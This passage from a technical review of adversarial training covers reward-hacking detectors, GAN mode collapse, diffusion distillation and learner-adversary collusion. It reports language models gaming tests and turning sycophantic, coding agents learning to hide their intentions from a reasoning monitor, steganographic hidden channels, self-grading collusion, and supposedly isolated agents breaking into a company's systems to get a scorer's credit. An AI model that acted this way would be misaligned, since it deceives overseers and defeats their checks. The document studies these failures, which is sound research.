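Twelve experienced musicians then played with three anonymised systems: the imitation-only model, an earlier reinforcement-learning system called ReaLchords, and the new one. They rated how well the harmony matched, how quickly the system adapted and how much control they felt. The new system had the highest average on all three questions. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and control but not for harmony. The ratings are a useful check because the musicians were outside the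 training loop. But they can't isolate the effect of the discriminator, because the musicians did not play with the version that lacked only the discriminator. ReaLchords had also trained on less data and without the bonus for varied choices.

One of the team's further tests shows a limit of the method. When they removed the rule penalties and kept the discriminator, the policy began to produce structurally invalid chord sequences. These should be easy to tell from real songs, but the discriminator might have failed to prevent them even if it recognised them as fakes. Its reward term, $-\log(1-D)$, can never fall below zero, so an obvious fake earns little or no reward from the discriminator but isn't penalised. If invalid sequences earn enough coherence reward, the policy can still score well by producing them. Restoring the one penalty for invalid output, a fixed rule, solved the problem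 that the adaptive discriminator had not.

### The Hacker and the Auditor

The reward audit by Beigi and colleagues avoids this weakness by multiplying where Wu and colleagues add:

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R(x,y)\cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $A$ is again the Auditor's estimate that an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is genuine, so an answer the Auditor firmly rejects loses nearly all of its reward, not just a bonus. On coding tasks, the researchers set $\gamma = 3$. Among answers with high original rewards, genuine ones kept about 80 percent of their reward on average and exploits kept about 7 percent.

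The Auditor first trains in a contest with the Hacker, a language model that earns

$$R(x,y) + \lambda \log A(x,y),$$

less a KL penalty. The logarithm is zero when the Auditor fully trusts an answer and strongly negative when it suspects an exploit, so the Hacker needs answers that score well and also look genuine. The schedule is almost the same as in the music system. The Auditor updates once for every five Hacker updates during the first 200 steps, and later only when its average trust in the Hacker's recent answers exceeds 0.5. Paying the Hacker the gated reward itself turned out to be a mistake. It could earn that reward by giving good answers, and the share of its outputs that were verified exploits fell from 71 to 44 percent.

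The contest produced a judge, the Auditor, that detected exploits the reward model missed. Beigi and colleagues collected 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The reward model gave them nearly identical average scores of 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave 0.78 and 0.34, and the Auditor gave 0.89 and 0.21. The team also tested whether exploits could pass as genuine if they lay in the same direction as preferred answers. On a test set where only the exploits lay in that direction, the chance that the Auditor ranked a genuine answer above an exploit fell only from 82 to 79 percent.

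A separate policy then trained on the gated reward. All the trained versions used PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table gives the results for coding tasks with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Solutions that gamed the tests | Problems solved on held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Plain PPO | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 43.7% | 34.8% |
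| Adv-RM | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Adv-RM, which Alexander Bukharin and colleagues introduced in 2025, also trains an adversary to attack the reward model. The adversary searches for poor answers that the target reward model scores highly but other reward models do not, and the target is then retrained on them. Beigi and colleagues argue that this search misses exploits that work on all the reward models, since models trained on similar data have similar biases. Their own Hacker does not rely on disagreement between models. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers beat Adv-RM, but only by about 4 points.

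The Auditor beat the retrained reward model by a further 13.9 points, probably because it is a separate network with access to the reward model's activations, trained specifically to detect exploits and able to cancel a reward outright. Beigi and colleagues contrast the Auditor's continuous gating with the retrained model, which they call "a one-time fix that the policy can eventually route around", but both judges assess every answer from the final policy and both stay frozen while that policy trains. Beigi and colleagues report no version in which the Auditor keeps learning in the final stage, so their results support preparing a judge by adversarial training much more than updating it while the policy trains.

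Live adaptation is still desirable because a learner may start using kinds of exploit that a frozen judge was not prepared to detect. A Hacker trained only to game coding tests also became more sycophantic, giving up correct answers when a user disagreed. Its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, although nothing had rewarded it for this. Detection carried over less evenly. An Auditor trained on sycophancy could detect padded answers fairly well, and vice versa. But when an Auditor was trained on coding and tested on either of the others, or the reverse, it told a genuine answer from an exploit only 55 to 62 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

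### Preparing a judge for attacks it has not met

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this problem more systematically. They studied reward models together with models that rank search results, since both score texts. An attack therefore succeeds if an edited bad answer outscores a good one.

For reward models, they tried three attacks that edited a rejected answer. One made crude changes such as typing errors and repeated words, another used the model's gradients to choose which words to swap, and a third swapped in words that a language model found plausible. A fourth attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeded if the score rose. They trained reward models against different attacks, then ran each editing attack on 100 prompts for up to 512 steps.

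Against the ordinary reward model, crude edits succeeded 93.3 percent of the time, gradient-guided swaps 95.3 percent and plausible swaps 99.3 percent. Training on gradient-guided swaps cut that attack's success rate to 68.3 percent, but plausible swaps still succeeded 97 percent of the time. A model trained on several attacks together did best overall. Crude edits succeeded against it 62.7 percent of the time and gradient-guided swaps 64.7 percent, but plausible swaps still succeeded 97 percent of the time, although they needed about 83 steps on average, up from 49. Inserted sentences almost never raised its scores, down from 2.3 percent of cases. Among the search models, resistance to edits was often only weakly related to resistance to inserted sentences.

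A policy in training can't apply these edits to its answers at will, so a more practical test is whether it learns better from a hardened reward model. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on an ordinary reward model and on hardened ones. With the hardened models, the policy drifted less from its starting point, and another language model preferred its answers by a small but significant margin, with 46 percent wins and 40 percent losses in a typical comparison. The most heavily hardened reward model was slightly worse than the ordinary one at predicting preferences on clean data, but it trained a better policy. Accuracy on ordinary answers is evidently a poor guide to how well a reward model withstands optimisation.

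These judges were also frozen while the policy trained. The evaluator that preferred the resulting policies was a language model rather than a person, so it could share some of the reward model's biases.

### How strong should the judge be?

A weak judge gets fooled because it can't represent the difference between good work and an imitation of it. Beigi and colleagues found that Auditors with 5 to 10 million parameters missed many exploits. Padded answers needed an Auditor of about 25 million parameters, sycophancy 35 million and gamed tests 50 million, presumably because gaming is subtler. (A judge that shares weights with the learner has the further handicap of sharing its errors.)

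A judge that is strong at the start of training can also weaken as the learner adapts. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor read the written reasoning of coding agents and was good at catching cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the agents learned to leave their intentions out of their reasoning and kept cheating. The monitor's early success had depended on the agents having no reason to hide their intentions.

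The opposite failure is less intuitive. Reinforcement learning works by comparison: it makes an output more likely to the extent that its reward beats the average. In simplified form, the update after $n$ outputs is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (R_i - \bar R)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i),$$

where $\bar R$ is their average reward. If all the rewards are equal, the update is zero. Suppose a discriminator gives three chord sequences probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 of being real. By the formula that Wu and colleagues use, they earn 0.22, 0.51 and 0.92, and the policy can tell which direction to move in. A much better discriminator might give them 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, and then they earn almost exactly those amounts. The order is the same, but the differences are now so small that the coherence reward swamps them. The policy goes back to exploiting the coherence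 reward, even though the judge has correctly identified every sequence as fake.

This is why both systems stop the judge from learning when it gets too far ahead. Tests by Beigi and colleagues suggest that this balance matters moderately. With one Auditor update for every three Hacker updates, the share of gamed solutions rose from 18.4 to 24.1 percent. With one for every ten, it was 22.2 percent. Removing the warm-up period raised it to 25.5 percent. All three figures are still well below the 32.3 percent for the retrained reward model. The judge's learning speed relative to its opponent needs controlling, but its size caused no such trouble, since an Auditor with 85 million parameters did slightly better than the smaller ones.

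Giving a discriminator more information can also make it less useful. When Wu and colleagues gave their discriminator the melody as well as the chords, diversity on held-out songs fell from 26.6 to 23.5 and harmony from 0.497 to 0.467. They suspect it began to memorise particular songs, which would make it easy to tell real sequences from generated ones without helping the policy learn anything about music.

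The difficulty arises because a discriminator estimates where a sequence came from. No generated sequence came from the dataset, so a perfect discriminator would reject them all, good and bad alike. A perfect judge of quality would not cause this problem, provided the learner sometimes produced work good enough to earn a higher score. Amodei and colleagues' condition that the checking agent be more powerful than the agent it checks therefore makes sense for a judge of quality, but a discriminator has to stay close enough to the learner in ability that some of the learner's fakes still look partly real.

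## Mode collapse in generative adversarial networks

An adversary that scores one output at a time can miss a fault that shows only across many outputs. The best-known example in generative adversarial networks (GANs) is mode collapse, in which the generator produces convincing images with far too little variety. This challenges the second premise, because the discriminator retrains constantly on the generator's latest images and can still fail to correct the fault.

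### What the ideal discriminator would do

The method comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an output $G(z)$, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an output $x$ came from the real data. They train on opposite sides of one objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

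The discriminator raises this number by rating real images high and generated ones low. The generator lowers it by producing images that the discriminator rates as real. Against a fixed generator, the discriminator's best response is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}.$$

If an image is three times as common in the data as in the generator's output, the ideal discriminator $D^*$ gives it 0.75. Substituting $D^*$ into the objective gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the generator's distribution differs from the data's and is zero only when the two are identical. The generator therefore does best only by matching the data exactly, and the discriminator then gives every image 1/2.

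So a collapsed generator always loses the ideal game. But the proof assumes that both networks can represent any function, and that the discriminator reaches its best response before each small change to the generator. In their experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues instead alternated updates to the two networks. They warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which a generator trained for too long without a discriminator update maps many values of $z$ to the same output.

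### Collapse with two modes

Suppose the data consist of two equally common outputs, A and B, and the generator currently produces A 60 percent of the time. The ideal discriminator gives A a rating of $0.5/(0.5+0.6) = 0.45$ and B a rating of $0.5/(0.5+0.4) = 0.56$. The generator's score is an average over its outputs, so if these ratings stay fixed, it does best by going from producing A slightly too often to producing only B.

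The discriminator then retrains, and B's rating falls to $0.5/(0.5+1) = 0.33$ while A's rises to 1. The generator now does best by producing only A, so the discriminator retrains again and lowers A's rating. Each time, the discriminator correctly identifies which output is too common, but its correction sends the generator to the other mode.

Real generators take small steps and don't jump straight to a best response. However, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that the best generator against any fixed discriminator puts all its probability on a single point, so each ordinary update is a partial collapse towards that point. When they trained a small GAN on eight clusters of points arranged in a ring, the generator moved from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time. (Alternating updates go round in circles even in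 very simple games, such as matching pennies.)

Collapse is also hard to reverse. According to *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), the discriminator learns to classify the repeated image as fake, but its gradient is the same for every copy, so the copies all change in the same way.

This form of collapse is a failure of optimisation. In the two-mode game, the objective under the discriminator's best response is −0.95 for a generator that produces only A and −1.39 for one that produces both modes equally. The generator is trained to minimise this objective, so it would produce both modes equally if its training accounted for the discriminator's response.

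### Why a small discriminator can miss the fault at equilibrium

Better optimisation would not remove every form of collapse, as Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*. Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of discriminators with $p$ parameters each. The following quantity measures how well the best of them can separate two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$:

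$$d(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{D\in\mathcal F}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}\big[\phi(1-D(y))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[\phi(D(x))\big]\Big) - 2\,\phi\big(\tfrac12\big).$$

With $\phi = \log$, this is the original GAN objective minus the score for always answering 1/2. A value of zero means no discriminator in the class does better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that $\phi$ is concave, takes values between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, and changes no faster than a rate $L_\phi$. (The plain logarithm is unbounded, so a slightly modified version has to stand in for it.) It also assumes that a discriminator's output changes no faster than a rate $L$ as its parameters change. Take any distribution $\mu$, draw $m$ samples from it, and let $\hat\mu$ be the distribution that produces only those $m$ samples, each equally often. Then there is a universal constant $c$ such that, whenever

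$$m \;\ge\; \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi\, p/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2},$$

the inequality $d(\mu,\hat\mu) \le \epsilon$ holds with probability at least $1-e^{-p}$.

A generator with only about $p/\epsilon^2$ different images (ignoring constants and logarithms) can come within $\epsilon$ of fooling every discriminator with $p$ parameters, however varied the real images are. This is because a network of limited size can compute only a limited number of meaningfully different functions, and a large enough random sample of real images gives nearly the right average for all of them at once. Showing the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

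Arora and colleagues also proved that such a pair can be stable. If every image can be imitated by some generator, then an equal mixture of about $p/\epsilon^2$ generators forms an approximate equilibrium with a discriminator that always answers 1/2. Neither side can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing its strategy.

This is a case of proxy exploitation. The true aim is to learn the whole distribution, and the proxy is the score against discriminators of a certain size. A generator that produces only a small set of images gets almost the best possible score on the proxy, so further training does almost nothing to increase its variety. Its exploitability within that class of discriminators is close to zero, meaning that even a perfectly trained discriminator of the same size could barely tell its images from real data. The individual images need not be faulty, since in the theorem's example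 every one is a genuine sample of the real data. The failure comes from the discriminator's limited size rather than the payoff rule, because the same rule with an unlimited discriminator would penalise the missing images.

The theorem shows that these solutions exist, but not that training finds them. The result is also less worrying for large networks. For a discriminator with a million parameters and $\epsilon = 0.1$, $p/\epsilon^2$ is 100 million images, and few users would consider a generator with that many distinct outputs to have collapsed.

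### Counting images with the birthday paradox

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, adapted the birthday paradox to find out how many different images real GANs produce. In a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people.

1. Draw a batch of $s$ images from the generator.
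2. Have a program pick out the 20 or so most similar pairs.
3. Have a person look at these pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches. If about half the batches of size $s$ contain a duplicate, the generator has roughly $s^2$ different outputs.

For $N$ equally likely outputs, the chance of at least one repeat among $M$ samples is about

$$1 - e^{-M^2/2N}.$$

Setting this probability to one half gives $M = \sqrt{2N\ln 2}$. With 10,000 possible outputs, $M$ is about 118, so a batch of 118 images has an even chance of containing a repeat. Squaring 118 gives about 13,900, so the $s^2$ rule slightly overestimates the number of possible outputs when all are equally likely, but it can badly underestimate the number when they are not. A generator that produced one particular image 10 percent of the time would probably repeat it within 20 samples, however varied the rest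 of its output. Arora and Zhang would also count this as a fault.

They first tested GANs trained on CelebA, a set of just over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. A standard design called DCGAN needed batches of only about 400 faces for duplicates to be likely, which implies that it could produce fewer than 160,000 different faces, less than the number of photographs in the training set. The generator wasn't copying those photographs, since the nearest ones were visibly different from the duplicates. Another design, ALI, needed batches of about 1,000, which implies about a million different faces. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the most realistic generator available needed 500 images for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, but only 50 for cars and frogs. A batch of 50 implies about 2,500 different cars, fewer than the 6,000 in the dataset.

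Arora and Zhang then trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight different sizes. Diversity grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off, roughly as the theorem suggests. They call this a crude first test. The numbers of faces are far below 100 million, so limited capacity may be only part of the explanation, and the discriminators may have missed faults that a better-trained network of the same size would have found.

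The test compares images with one another, and a person outside the training loop decides what counts as a repeat, which is why it detects repetition that the discriminator misses. It didn't work on another type of generator, because the images were too blurry for anyone to tell whether two of them matched.

### Remedies, and what each one changes

Metz and colleagues account for the discriminator's response when they update the generator. Before each generator update, they simulate $K$ further steps of discriminator training and compute the generator's gradient through those steps. The gradient then includes a term for how the discriminator would change in response to the generator. In the two-mode example, the gradient now reflects that B's rating will fall if the generator moves all its output there. Giving the discriminator extra updates would not have this effect, because the generator's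 gradient would still be computed with the discriminator held fixed.

With ten simulated steps, the generator quickly spread over all eight clusters in the ring. Metz and colleagues also used a dataset now called StackedMNIST, whose images each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations, or modes. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, ordinary training covered 31 modes on average, and ten simulated steps raised this to 327. With a discriminator half the generator's size, the averages were 628 with ordinary training and 817 with ten simulated steps. Doubling the discriminator's relative size increased coverage more than adding simulated steps did, which again suggests that the discriminator's capacity matters. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) likewise found that enlarging the discriminator improved results more than enlarging the generator,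 although its score combines image quality and diversity.

Another remedy lets the discriminator examine several images together. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* gives it information about the rest of the batch when it classifies each image. *PacGAN* (2017) has it classify small groups of images, all real or all generated, and includes a proof that this penalises collapse. In the two-mode example, real pairs are AA, AB, BA and BB, each a quarter of the time. A generator stuck on A always produces AA, and the ideal discriminator rates that pair at $0.25/(0.25+1) = 0.2$, down from 0.33 for a single A. But small groups expose only severe collapse. If a generator produces 160,000 equally likely faces, on average only one pair of images in 160,000 will match, so the discriminator would need to compare hundreds of images at a time to detect the repetition.

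*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) changes the measure of distance. Its discriminator, called a critic, gives a score instead of a probability, and the best critic's scores yield the least work needed to move probability from the generated distribution to the real one. Unlike the discriminator for chord sequences, a critic can get far ahead of the generator and still provide a useful gradient. *Wasserstein GAN* argues that designers can therefore train the critic until it is optimal, and that this makes collapse impossible because collapse comes from optimising against a fixed discriminator. This is a reasonable answer to the cycling between A and B, but not to the theorem of Arora and colleagues, which covers this objective too because a real critic is also a network of limited size.

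The critic's score must not change too steeply between similar images. *Wasserstein GAN* enforced this by clipping its weights. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced the clipping with a penalty on the gradient, a method called WGAN-GP.

The relativistic loss changes what the discriminator compares. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, proposed scoring a real image relative to a generated one. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, build their model, R3GAN, on a paired version of this loss:

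$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{z,\,x}\big[f\big(D(G(z)) - D(x)\big)\big], \qquad f(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t}).$$

Here $D$ gives an unrestricted score. Under the classic loss, a single boundary may separate all real images from all generated ones, and the generator can succeed by moving all its images just across that boundary at one place. Pairing each generated image with a real one in effect keeps a boundary near every real image. Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Sun and colleagues that the classic loss has exponentially many poor solutions in which the generator can get stuck, while the paired loss has none that drop modes. A good solution may still be hard to reach, so Huang and colleagues add two penalties on steep changes in the discriminator's score, one around real images and one around generated ones.

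In tests on StackedMNIST with the same small networks, training broke down under both losses when the only penalty was the one around real images. With both penalties, the classic loss covered 693 modes and the relativistic loss covered all 1,000. The full R3GAN also covered all 1,000, compared with 99 for DCGAN, 940 for the widely used StyleGAN2, 959 for WGAN-GP and 992 for PacGAN.

This is strong evidence that the choice of loss matters. But a generator could get a perfect score on this test with one picture of each combination, so the test can't rule out the kind of collapse in the theorem. Recall, which estimates how much of the real data the generated images cover, is more demanding. R3GAN's recall on a standard set of faces was 0.49, against 0.43 for StyleGAN2. On small ImageNet pictures, its recall was 0.59, slightly below the roughly 0.63 of many diffusion models, which create an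 image by removing noise step by step.

### Discriminators in diffusion distillation

Mode collapse "remains the central concern with adversarial training", according to *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026). It now also affects diffusion models, because developers often use discriminators to speed them up. In distillation, a student model learns to do in a few steps what its teacher does in perhaps 50. The student may then produce nearly the same image for a given prompt, even from different noise. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) distinguishes this from the older problem of dropping whole parts of a dataset.

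Testing one image per prompt can't reveal the loss of diversity. Suppose one model satisfies half the prompts 90 percent of the time and never satisfies the rest, while another satisfies every prompt 20 percent of the time. With one image per prompt, the first model succeeds 45 percent of the time and the second 20 percent. With 16 images per prompt, the second produces at least one success for 97 percent of prompts and the first for only 50 percent.

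*Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of comparison on five teacher-student pairs and four benchmarks, with 256 images per prompt. Every student did better than its teacher with one image per prompt, but the teacher overtook it in 16 of the 20 comparisons as the number of images grew.

Those students differed in many ways, so the researchers also distilled one teacher, FLUX.1-dev, into the same four-step student using different losses. The student trained with a purely adversarial loss beat the teacher with up to 16 images per prompt but fell behind at 32 and 64. Its images for a given prompt were also much more alike than the teacher's. A student trained by MeanFlow, which imitates the teacher's path from noise to image without a discriminator, stayed ahead of the teacher throughout, and its images remained diverse.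 The comparison covers only one teacher and relies on an automatic grader to decide which images succeeded, but it is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether the discriminator causes the collapse.

Discriminators can also restore some diversity when another loss has removed it. Distribution matching distillation (DMD) compares the student's distribution with the teacher's, but averages over the student's own outputs, so a mode that the student has dropped contributes no gradient to bring it back (*Data-Forcing Distillation*, 2026). In *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained students with and without a discriminator on the same budget, and also tested their own method, DP-DMD, which has no discriminator. For two teacher models, the table gives a diversity score based on how much nine images for the same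 prompt differ.

| Model | Diversity, SD3.5-Medium | Diversity, SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.240 | 0.219 |
| DMD | 0.137 | 0.109 |
| DMD with discriminator | 0.183 | 0.126 |
| DP-DMD | 0.179 | 0.173 |

The discriminator recovered about 45 percent of the lost diversity for SD3.5-Medium and 15 percent for SDXL. These figures may overstate the recovery. On a second measure, which is more sensitive to the meaning of the images, the discriminator slightly reduced SDXL's diversity, and Wu, Li and colleagues warn that visual artefacts can make images look more varied than they are.

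DP-DMD trains the student's first step to imitate the teacher's partly finished image from the same noise, because early steps determine most of the layout. It then stops the DMD loss from changing that step. This probably works because every noise input has its own target, so the loss directly penalizes a student that turns many inputs into one image. A discriminator provides no such target. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) notes that the GAN objective does not specify which noise should produce which output.

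By contrast, *Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) argues that a learned discriminator should replace the DMD loss, since it can represent differences that a fixed formula would miss. Adding a discriminator to DMD, it argues, only balances one loss against another. As evidence, it shows that the DMD loss fell steadily during training even though it was not optimised directly. But a low DMD loss is weak evidence of diversity, because students trained on that loss lose diversity.

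Restoring diversity to a distilled student model that has already collapsed may not require a discriminator. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) found that most of the diversity loss occurs in the first step, and that small adapters trained only for that step, without an adversarial loss, can recover a substantial part of the lost diversity.

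## Collusion between learner and adversary

An adversary can sometimes score well while the learner's faults remain, so neither side gains anything from exposing them. This outcome is collusion, and it contradicts the third premise, that the adversary gains only by exposing real failures. It differs from mode collapse, where the discriminators would have scored higher by finding the faults they missed. Collusion requires no intent, since two networks can reach it by following the updates that raise their scores.

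Collusion can refer to at least three situations. In hidden cooperation, one network passes the other information that lets both succeed at a test without doing what the designers wanted to measure. In an easy truce, both networks settle into undemanding behaviour that earns high reward. In a shared blind spot, the learner and adversary make the same mistake without coordinating, often because they come from the same model or similar data, so the adversary accepts bad work that it can't tell from good. These situations need different remedies. For example, blocking a channel between the two networks stops hidden cooperation but doesn't correct a shared mistake.

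### How CycleGAN passed its reconstruction test

CycleGAN, the system that turned aerial photographs into street maps and back, is the clearest case of hidden cooperation. It has two generators: $F$ turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and $G$ turns a map $y$ into a photograph. Discriminators judge whether the results look real, but a realistic map could still show the wrong place. The designers therefore added a reconstruction test, which penalises

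$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|.$$

They hoped that if $G$ could recover the photograph from the map, the map would have to show the right streets and buildings.

But an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to pass this test, because it doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained the system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, and it still produced nearly perfect reconstructions. One reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed that roof as solid grey.

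Chu and colleagues altered the maps to find out where the detail was. Random noise of only 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint for a person to notice, changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction, while smoother changes had little effect. So $G$ relied mainly on a faint, fine-grained pattern that $F$ had added, and much less on the visible map.

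Chu and colleagues could also take almost any map and add a faint pattern, computed to make $G$ produce a photograph of their choice. As training continued, weaker patterns were enough, so $G$ was growing more sensitive to hidden signals. They describe $G$ as "cooperating", which makes sense because both generators train to reduce the same reconstruction error, even though $G$ was supposed to serve as a check on $F$. The discriminators were the only real adversaries. They could in principle have learned to detect the pattern, since real maps don't contain it, but they evidently did not detect it well enough to stop it.

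One suggested fix is to add a fourth channel to the map for the extra information. This would remove the need to hide it, but a good reconstruction would then be even weaker evidence that the visible map is right.

Agents built on language models can find their own communication channels. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI ran in July 2026 with agents that were meant to be isolated from one another. The agents began exchanging messages through a package repository and together broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to an independent investigation, they were trying to get the evaluation's scorer to give them credit for impossible tasks.

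### Mediocre stable states

A learner and its adversary can settle into easy play without a hidden channel for coordinating. Researchers in coevolution, where populations of programs improve by competing with each other, have known about this problem for decades. Ficici and Pollack wrote in 1998 about "mediocre stable states", which *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) describes as a stable equilibrium in which both sides stop innovating. The competition continues, but neither side gains by playing differently, even though much better play exists.

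Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, list several ways players can collude in games. Two players may draw every game, take turns giving each other easy wins by opening with bad moves, or keep to one narrow style of play, which leaves them vulnerable to anyone who plays differently.

The narrowing comes from a feedback loop. Suppose a game can go into region X or region Y, and player A happens to be better at X. A gains by steering games into X. Its opponent B then meets mostly X, so B also specialises in X and starts steering games there. But as B gets stronger in X, A gains less from playing there. Competition can therefore reinforce this specialisation or break it up, depending on which effect is stronger.

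Backgammon seems to resist collusion. Draws are impossible, the dice push players into positions they would not have chosen, and almost any position can eventually lead to any other, so no single move confines the game to one set of positions. Blair and Pollack describe a backgammon network that learned by a crude method. They added random noise to its weights, had the original play the mutant, and moved the original's weights 5 percent of the way towards the mutant's whenever the mutant won clearly enough. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40 percent of its games against a strong public program trained on expert preferences. They infer that much of the success came from the game and not the algorithm. Their explanation is still a hypothesis, but it suggests that designers should check whether the rules allow collusion before they look for a better opponent.

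### One network in both roles

Developers often use one language model as both learner and checker, which saves memory and computation. The model can then get more reward if the two roles avoid challenging each other than if both do their tasks as intended.

Suppose a network that works honestly solves 20 percent of its problems, and grades its own attempts with 70 percent accuracy. It could instead submit an empty answer, which is never right but which it grades correctly 99 percent of the time. If it earns one point for a right answer and one for a right grade, its average scores are

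$$\text{honest work: } 0.20 + 0.70 = 0.90, \qquad \text{empty answers: } 0 + 0.99 = 0.99.$$

Two separate networks would not have this problem, because a solver that earns points only for right answers would get 0.20 for honest work and nothing for empty answers. Giving less weight to grading also helps. If a right grade earns $\lambda$ points, honest work scores higher when $0.20 + 0.70\lambda > 0.99\lambda$, which means $\lambda < 0.69$. But the safe weight depends on how hard the problems are. If the network can solve only 2 percent of them, $\lambda$ must be below 0.07.

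Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained one language model to write programs and to score pairs of its own programs. They warn of an "Empty Solution Loop": if the model practises grading on pairs in which both programs are wrong, it may drift towards empty or obviously wrong programs because these are easy to grade. Test cases determine both rewards in this system, so accurate ground truth does not prevent the loop by itself. The problem is that the combined payoff rewards easy grading. (The incentive is less direct than in the example above. The grading reward trains the model's grades and not its programs, so any drift in the programs has to come through the weights the two roles share.)

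Their solution is to train grading only on pairs with at least one correct program. A model that submits only empty programs then has nothing to grade and earns no reward. A second rule stops the grader from giving everything a middling score. Scores are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the grader earns a reward only for scores within 0.2 of the true score, so a score of 0.5 never earns one. With these rules, joint training raised the accuracy of single solutions by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points on three coding benchmarks, compared with reinforcement learning on programming alone. The model also selected better solutions when it practised grading on its latest programs than on programs collected before training. An adaptive checker can therefore be useful even when it shares all its weights with the learner, provided the reward rules prevent this collusion.

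Without test cases, a simpler truce becomes available. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, converted each instruction into a checklist and had the model judge whether its own response satisfied each item. The reward depended on how many items the model judged satisfied. Write $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability of response $y$ and $R_\theta(y)$ for the score the model gives it. The expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) R_\theta(y)$, and by the product rule

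$$\nabla J = \sum_y R_\theta(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y) \;+\; \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla R_\theta(y).$$

The first sum makes high-scoring responses more likely. The second raises the scores of responses the model already gives, and it vanishes when the judge is a separate model. Dash and colleagues call the problem gradient coupling. They also point to correlated priors, meaning a model is likely to be overconfident about the responses it finds easiest to produce.

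The result was "always-yes collapse", in which the model approves nearly everything. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, accuracy fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent over 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues then added three safeguards. First, the model also trained on judgments with known correct labels. Second, it trained on its own recent judgments. For these, an item counted as satisfied if at least 75 percent of repeated votes were Yes and as failed if at most 37.5 percent were. Third, a penalty discouraged Yes votes on responses that had failed the checklist overall. With all three safeguards and eight votes per item, accuracy reached 77.0 percent after 100 steps.

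This gain is small compared with that from a separate judge, the frozen model GPT-OSS-20B, which raised accuracy to 82.4 percent in 200 steps using the same checklists. With a frozen copy of the original model as judge, accuracy neither improved nor collapsed, and was still 73.8 percent after 200 steps. The runs differed in length, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a weak judge does much more harm when the learner's updates can change it.

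### When accepting unchecked work pays

Separate agents can also reach a truce, even when all the feedback they receive is accurate. Luo and colleagues studied pairs of agents over ten episodes. In each episode, both agents complete a task and review each other's work. The rule is to accept work only after receiving the complete log of how it was done. In the main setting, messages are too short to hold a complete log, so the agents should always reject. After each episode, they learn whether their verdicts matched the true quality of the work. They write themselves notes for later episodes, but their weights don't change.

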